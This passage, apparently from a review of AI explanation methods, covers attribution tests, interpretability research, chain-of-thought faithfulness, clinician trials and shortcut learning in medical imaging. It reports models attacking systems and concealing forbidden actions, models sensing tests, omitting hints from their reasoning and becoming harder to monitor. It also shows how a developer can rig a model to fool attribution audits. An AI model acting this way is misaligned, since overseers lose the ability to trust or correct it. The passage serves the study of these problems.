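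SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The poor results on tabular data are more serious than those on images, because the image tests concerned single pixels and people usually read heatmaps by region, whereas a single tabular feature may be an applicant's income.

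The proposed remedy is to state the question exactly and answer it by calculating the network's output. To find out whether raising x2 from 0.6 to 0.7 raises y, we can calculate y at (0.4, 0.7), which is 1.1. To find out what happens when an input is set to zero, we can calculate y at (0, 0.6) and (0.4, 0), where it drops by 0.4 without x1 and by 0.2 without x2. Neither pair of attributions gives these numbers.

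Broad questions about a network take many more runs to answer than narrow ones. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that contain a watermark and ask whether changing them by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the network's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 random trials detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false positives. By the same calculation, 20 pixels would take about 200 million trials. Checking whether the diagnosis changes when the watermark is painted over takes only one extra run, but the edited image may look unlike anything the network was trained on.

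### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this, one that replaces the network's weights with random numbers and another that trains a network on examples with shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts the best-known finding, that guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail the first test. Both methods are modified versions of the gradient, and their heatmaps look convincing largely because they trace the edges in the image, which don't depend on the weights.

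Recent methods give mixed results. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares heatmaps from trained and randomised networks on 100 photographs, because its method's heatmaps also resemble edge drawings. The areas marked by the two maps shared only about 4% of their combined area, so the maps depended on the network's training despite this resemblance. In contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a method called SplitLRP ranked pixels almost identically after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with a correlation of about 1.00.

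The test result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. They often use cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that are proportional to each other. It is a poor measure for maps without negative numbers, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8 although they rank the two features in opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for medical images with a built-in explanation. The explanation's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that it failed the test. Comparing only the top tenth of image patches suggests that it passed, because these overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

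*Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that similarity between heatmaps can stay misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives even in a randomised network. A method that fails the test may therefore be better than its result suggests. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains the network. A program that scattered bright spots at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass without explaining anything, because it would produce a new heatmap for every set of weights.

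*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that several techniques more ambitious than heatmaps, including experiments that intervene inside a network, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper compares this problem to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard statistical analysis showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. This seems a reasonable minimum, since the salmon result disappears when the analysis is corrected for the number of comparisons.

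### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a correct explanation to compare against by training a network whose reasons they know. They plant a shortcut, an irrelevant cue that gives away the answer in the training data, and check whether the explanation reveals it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier each time. Lower accuracy on images without the block indicates that a classifier relies more on the block. As this accuracy falls, a faithful explanation method should give less weight to the object's real features.

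*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with photographs of dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. As the planted patch became more common in the training data, networks became more likely to mistake a ship with the patch for a dog. A growing share of the pixels that the explanations ranked as most important also lay inside the patch.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests networks that receive both an image and a text. The method calculates how much of a decision comes from each and flags cases where the split is unusual. On handwritten digits, a mark planted in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. Overall, the method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But each group contained at most 15 inputs. By the rule of three, 15 inputs without a false alarm only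 show that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%. Because the method compares each case with a set of reference inputs, it might also miss a shortcut that is common in that set.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites experiments by Bastings and colleagues, who planted artificial words in texts as shortcuts. How well each attribution method found these words depended on the type of shortcut and was very sensitive to the method's settings. An auditor who does not know the shortcut cannot tell which settings would reveal it.

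Tests with coloured blocks are also easier than many real cases, because a heatmap can mark where the block is. If a network instead relies on the overall brightness of a scan, which may depend on the scanner, every pixel contributes a little and no region of the heatmap looks suspicious.

### Disagreement and concealment

Different methods often explain the same text differently, according to work by Madsen and colleagues and by Kamp and colleagues cited in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. *qZACH-ViT* shows the same problem on a retinal scan. The network and its diagnosis were the same throughout, but gradient-based maps and maps made by covering parts of the image emphasised a narrow strip near the bottom, while other methods spread the importance more widely.

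As with the two-ReLU network, the methods may measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that any of them is broken. But someone who can choose the method after seeing the results can often choose the explanation. Agreement does not prove faithfulness either. Gradient times input and integrated gradients agree at (0.4, 0.6), but neither shows that removing x1 would lower the output more than removing x2.

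A dishonest developer can build a network whose explanations hide what it uses. SHAP and LIME run the network on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. For a loan application, replacing the features one at a time may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The developer can add a component that recognises such impossible applicants and ignores their postcodes. The attribution for postcode will then be small, even though the network still uses the postcodes of real applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof gives another way to do this. For any behaviour near an input, it constructs a model with whatever attribution the developer wants, including zero, and the same model works against every complete and linear method.

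*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that changes to an image too small to see can dramatically alter gradient-based explanations, much as adversarial examples alter a network's decisions. This is a problem for engineers who try to remove shortcuts by training a network until its explanations give no weight to areas that people have marked as irrelevant. If the training only controls the gradient at the training examples, the explanations may look right there while the shortcut still affects the network's decisions on other inputs.

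An auditor can guard against such tricks by changing only the postcodes of real applicants and checking whether the decisions change. This again queries the network directly, and the auditor uses the explanation, if at all, only to choose which feature to test.

### Reading the mechanism

Attribution methods assign shares of the output to the inputs without describing the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. Their basic unit is often a learned feature, a pattern in a layer's numbers that stands for something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. Because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. A circuit is a group of features and connections that together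 produce some behaviour.

An attribution graph shows the active features for one prompt, with arrows that indicate how much each contributes to the next. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in the 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* to trace the steps a model takes to compute a response. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. To test this path, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

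The same kind of test works on the two-ReLU network. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the second ReLU contributes nothing at (0.4, 0.6). Forcing its output to 0 leaves y at 1.0, which fits the explanation. At (0.5, 0.2), y is also 1.0, but forcing the second ReLU's output to 0 lowers y to 0.7, so the same explanation would be wrong there. Interventions can also mislead. Forcing both ReLUs to output 2 gives y = 4, which no input between −1 and 1 can produce. Similarly, an experiment on a language model may put it into a state that never occurs in use, and its response may not show how it normally works.

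The researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out much of the computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that during 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems where it can measure progress on current models. Nanda (2025) supports this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to change whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers, worked better than more complex methods.

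Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, the most generous measure counted just 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and notes that they depend on what counts as one job.

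The essay drew enthusiasm and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. The two estimates may measure different things. We can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what billions of connections compute together. In the two-ReLU network, for example, we can label the second ReLU perfectly as "on when x1 is larger than x2", but this label alone does not tell us that y never exceeds 2.

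testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field's original aim included anticipating problems in unexpected situations. A label that researchers derive from ordinary texts may not describe what the neuron does on unusual ones. This objection is the most relevant to validation, because people can test the usual cases without any explanation.

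In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift like Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the company has urgent questions about current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey also expects the models' written reasoning to become less reliable evidence.

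The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal state into words. One is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a list of internal numbers in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so training pushes the first copy to include it.

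However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, or the text could contain invented details that do not affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Automated auditors with this tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

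Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It uses gradients to estimate how those layers affect later ones, averaged over many positions in a text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of research from 2026, some of these concepts represent intermediate steps in a model's reasoning and play a causal role in it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by separating out positions that contribute mostly noise, though they describe the result as preliminary. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate their internal states, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

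### What language models write about their own reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they can give reasons for an earlier answer on request. These explanations are far easier to read than a heatmap, but a model can write a convincing argument that played no part in producing its answer.

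Researchers can test whether a model reports its real reasons by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The test detects omissions well, but it reveals little about cases where the real reason is something the researchers did not plant.

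In another test, researchers insert a mistake into the model's chain of thought, or cut it short, and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same every time, the model probably did not need the text. A changed answer shows that the text had some influence, although the model may also have relied on things it did not write down.

A third approach compares a model's explanation of its answer with the mechanism that produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which adds the units and carries the one. That method is valid, but the model had not used it. Its training data probably contained no descriptions of its own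 internal calculation, though it contained many of school arithmetic.

A chain of thought is more trustworthy when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, because at least part of the computation then has to pass through the text. The theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal mentioned earlier, that transformers can solve harder problems as they write out more steps, gives this some support. As models learn to do more internally, fewer problems will require them to write out their steps.

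Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only the text these newer models produce will therefore miss more of what led to the answer, although the findings do not show that the models misrepresent their reasoning more often.

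Models may have some real access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, presents evidence for this. In its main experiment, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model processing unrelated text, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. That is far more often than it could by guessing, but not often enough for users to rely on such reports.

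## Experiments on how explanations affect clinicians

Researchers can only find out whether an explanation helps clinicians by giving it to them and counting their mistakes. An explanation that describes the network badly might still help a doctor, for example if it happens to point to a fracture the doctor had missed, and a faithful one might not help at all if the doctor misreads it. The most informative experiments measure how often clinicians are right on their own, with a network's answer, and with both the answer and an explanation. Without the second condition, researchers would credit the explanation with improvements that come from the answer.

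### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Clinicians over-rely on a network when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and doctors follow 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They get 68 cases right, 64 by following right answers and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, they get 74 right, although it has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. They also accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 16. If the network were right in only 40 cases, the same explanation would lower the number of cases the doctors get right from 44 to 42.

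An experiment therefore has to include cases with wrong advice and score them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment used only cases with correct advice, so it could not have detected over-reliance. Wrong advice can strongly affect even specialists. In *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2019), 11 pathologists used a network to tell two liver cancers apart. Correct advice roughly quadrupled their odds of a correct diagnosis, and wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. Across all cases, the network did not significantly change their accuracy.

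Many studies instead ask clinicians how much they trust a network. Doctors who follow more of its answers will probably also report more trust, so higher trust can go with more mistakes as easily as with fewer. Ratings of the explanations have a similar problem. For *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how closely heatmaps of brain scans matched their own clinical judgement. A heatmap that marks the tumour scores well even if the network based its answer on something else. Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand a network's explanations, as 27 eye doctors often did in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

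### A randomised experiment with biased models

In a study published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model's errors. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

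According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to receive the predictions only. The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, six with the model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the vignettes came with predictions from deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

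One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one for a model with this kind of bias. Its bright areas lie over the bones, whose density indicates the patient's age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour expected clinicians to see that something was wrong and ignore the prediction.

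On their own, clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* lists their accuracy with AI:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a biased model without them lowered it by 11.3. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

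By these figures, a model without explanations would do more harm than good if it behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients. With explanations, that threshold would rise to about a third. This would be a real improvement if it were confirmed, but a hospital would still need to know how often its model is biased.

Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, so they may have had no reason to treat an odd heatmap as a warning. Training might help, but this experiment did not test it.

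Smaller experiments have found similar results. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, randomly assigned 31 geneticists to see a network's predictions with or without explanations. The geneticists tried to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, and the network was wrong on a third of them. Its wrong predictions lowered the geneticists' accuracy by 21.3 points without explanations and by 20.5 points with them. Geneticists who saw explanations became less confident when the network was wrong, but they changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as those who saw only the predictions.

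Ud Din and colleagues also cite a test with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so an unfaithful attribution method cannot explain this result. Perhaps doctors do not look at explanations when they most need to. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the eye movements of intensive-care doctors as they examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for simulated sepsis. The doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

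### What the 2026 review found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. In 37 of them, the explanations were attributions, mostly heatmaps. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and clinicians considered them useful in 20 of 22 studies. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer when the network is wrong. Explanations improved safety in two of the six, reduced it in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two.

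Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, and the results of those eight depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but nobody tested whether the heatmaps changed a diagnosis. An experiment that tested this had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. If every surgeon graded every scan, it amounts to seven more correct grades out of 875. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% got worse.

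More detail can even be harmful. Another of the eight studies gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians understood the more detailed versions less well and made more mistakes with them, but their trust stayed about the same.

The review's reference list does not include Jabbour's experiment or the dermatology and radiography experiments described below. Those four experiments tested 743 people, compared with 861 in all the studies the review covers. Including them would probably have strengthened the review's main conclusion, that clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favorable than the explanations' effect on their decisions.

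### Two dermatology experiments with different results

A research group in Heidelberg tested a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The network explains its answers in dermatologists' terms, for example by naming a pattern of thick lines and outlining where it occurs. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that these explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a significant improvement with a newer version of the network. The accuracies in the table are averages of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly.

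| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Network's own accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Explanations shown | all those predicted | only the most confident |
| Other tasks | rating confidence and trust | none |
| Clinicians alone | 66.2% | not measured |
| With the network's answer | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With explanations as well | 73.2% | 82.7% |

The researchers suggest that the better network, the shorter explanations and the simpler task may account for the different results. Each is plausible, but the experiments can't separate their effects because all three changed at once.

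The results may not conflict. The gain was 0.9 points in 2024 and 2.8 points in 2025, and the published significance tests imply standard errors (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.9 and 1.1 points. The gains differ by 1.9 points, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference. Both experiments are compatible with a true gain of about 2 points.

Even that gain may come partly from seeing the images twice. In both experiments, clinicians first saw the images with the network's answer alone and later saw the same images with explanations. The researchers reply that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the evidence they cite is from radiology. A control group that saw the plain answers twice would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look. The 2025 gain is also small. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so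 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. In the subgroup of 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

The 2024 experiment illustrates why trust is a poor measure. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the network by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but accuracy hardly changed. Clinicians could also see when the network was uncertain, yet they trusted its uncertain answers almost exactly as much as its confident ones (average scores of 6.96 and 6.95).

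Clinicians accepted 63% of the network's wrong answers without explanations and 67.9% with them. The increase was not significant, but explanations are supposed to lower this rate. If the network was right about 80% of the time, the agreement figures imply that clinicians accepted about 81% of its right answers without explanations and 82% with them, so under-reliance (rejecting right answers) hardly changed.

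### Faulty explanations and a poor network

Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content by making the explanation worse while keeping the network's answer the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with a network that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared their choices with an expert panel's. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 when explanations were added. Adding explanations did not significantly reduce the error compared with the dose alone, although the clinicians' confidence rose at each step.

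Without telling the clinicians, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations for ten further cases, so that a number meant for one feature of the patient appeared next to another. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that clinicians did read the explanations, and that a bad explanation can make a good recommendation less useful. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop may have come from doctors sensibly becoming less confident when an explanation made no sense.

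He and colleagues adjusted the good explanations in this experiment to fit medical knowledge, for example by discouraging explanations in which a fall in blood glucose appears as a reason for more insulin. The adjustment changes the explanation but not the network, so if the network did raise the dose for a bad reason, the adjusted explanation could hide this from the doctor. Explanations that doctors find convincing may therefore be less faithful to the network, and a doctor would have no way to notice.

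Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested what happens when the network performs poorly. They asked 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants saw a heatmap first and then the network's diagnosis, which was right for 12 of the 21 examinations.

When the network was right, the participants' accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the diagnosis. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the diagnosis. Heatmaps were most harmful for examinations with a fracture or other abnormality, where they lowered accuracy from about 66% to 58%. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers and lost more accuracy when the network was wrong.

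Trust fell during the experiment, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. This drop was reasonable because the network was wrong 43% of the time, but both groups still followed some of its mistakes. The absolute accuracies are weak evidence of performance in hospitals, because nearly half of the participants looked at the X-rays on a phone.

### Similar cases and medical concepts

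A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A doctor who sees a suspicious feature in a highlighted area may assume that the network used it too. Chanda and colleagues gave this as a reason for naming medical features instead. Other researchers show doctors similar past cases, or an altered version of the scan that would have changed the network's output. Both methods have doctors compare alternatives, which might make them less likely to accept an answer passively.

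Ud Din and colleagues consider such methods more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence is limited. In their strongest study of examples, 118 people preferred altered images to heatmaps and reported more trust. The participants were not medical experts, and the main results were ratings. In a study of 16 clinicians, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, ten clinicians made better diagnoses when they saw evidence for and against each one.

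The best comparison for explanations that name medical concepts comes from prostate MRI. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly because the maps located suspicious areas inaccurately. In another, seven radiologists used concept-based explanations for the same kind of scan, with better results for both understanding and accuracy. In the largest study of this type, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasounds useful in about 75% of cases, but this is again an opinion. The two dermatology experiments, which also used medical concepts and had many more participants, suggest that any gain in accuracy is modest.

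In a test with six clinicians, explanations based on medical attributes and typical examples increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones, which suggests that these methods do not prevent over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result among the weaknesses of heatmaps, although it is evidence against the alternatives they recommend.

### Vignettes and real patients

Nearly all of these experiments used stored images or written cases. Clinicians in a hospital can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test, which might help them catch a network's mistakes. But they also have less time, and an editorial published with Jabbour's results argued that time pressure probably makes uncritical acceptance worse. Clinicians also see a different mix of cases in practice. Half the images in the 2025 dermatology experiment showed melanomas, and doctors had biopsied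 every lesion, whereas most moles in an ordinary clinic are clearly harmless.

Only four of the 51 studies in the review involved real patients or something close to that. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a network's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three medical centres graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with the help of a network and its explanations. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to distrust a network, and the reviewers found almost no data on whether patients fared better.

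## Failures and operating records in medicine and driving

A hospital that buys a diagnostic network usually relies on accuracy figures from other hospitals. Those figures can mislead even if the testers kept the test images separate from the training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that both sets often contain the same irrelevant cues, so a network that relies on those cues still scores well. The best-known examples come from chest X-rays.

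### Pneumonia and the hospital's markings

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on new X-rays from both and from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

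The AUC was 0.931 at the two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia at the training hospitals but only 23% in Indiana. The Indiana AUC is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The results from the training hospitals already contained a clue, because the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at NIH alone, well below the figure for the two together. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases but only about one in five of the other X-rays. Scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH X-ray, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

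The network could easily have learned this rule. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each one. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

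Even so, a network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses. Zech and colleagues tested this by training new networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the total number of pneumonia cases the same and changed only how many came from each hospital.

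| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the correct answer, the network scored higher at the training hospitals and tended to score lower in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Training a network for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart without error.

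### COVID-19 and chest drains

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks could therefore use any difference between the sources to identify the COVID-19 patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach by combining 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with NIH's large collection of earlier X-rays. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

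Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the second patient by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The heatmaps were useful for suggesting what to test, but the evidence that the markers affected the prediction came from the swap.

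DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays, even at new hospitals. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

Chest drains are a more dangerous example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray usually means somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) calls relying on drains a typical shortcut. A network that recognises drains can score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. Testers can detect the problem by scoring the network separately on patients without drains, but only if they have thought of drains as a possible shortcut.

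### What recent studies found

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real X-rays to add or change signs of disease, and its tests suggest that current networks that look for several diseases at once may still use shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, collecting more images does not necessarily help, but selecting them carefully may. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts. Its tests showed that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. The result for those three collections rules out only the shortcuts the networks were trained to detect.

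A network can also fail at a new hospital while ranking patients well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The average AUC, a measure of ranking, fell slightly at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, where the test labels were probably more accurate. But at the threshold chosen for NIH, one network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases and the other network found none.

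These results are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network flags edema when its score is above 0.6, and every score is 0.3 lower on images from a new hospital. Patients with edema still rank above the others, but the network flags hardly anyone. The new hospital can correct this by choosing its own threshold, if it has enough local X-rays with known diagnoses.

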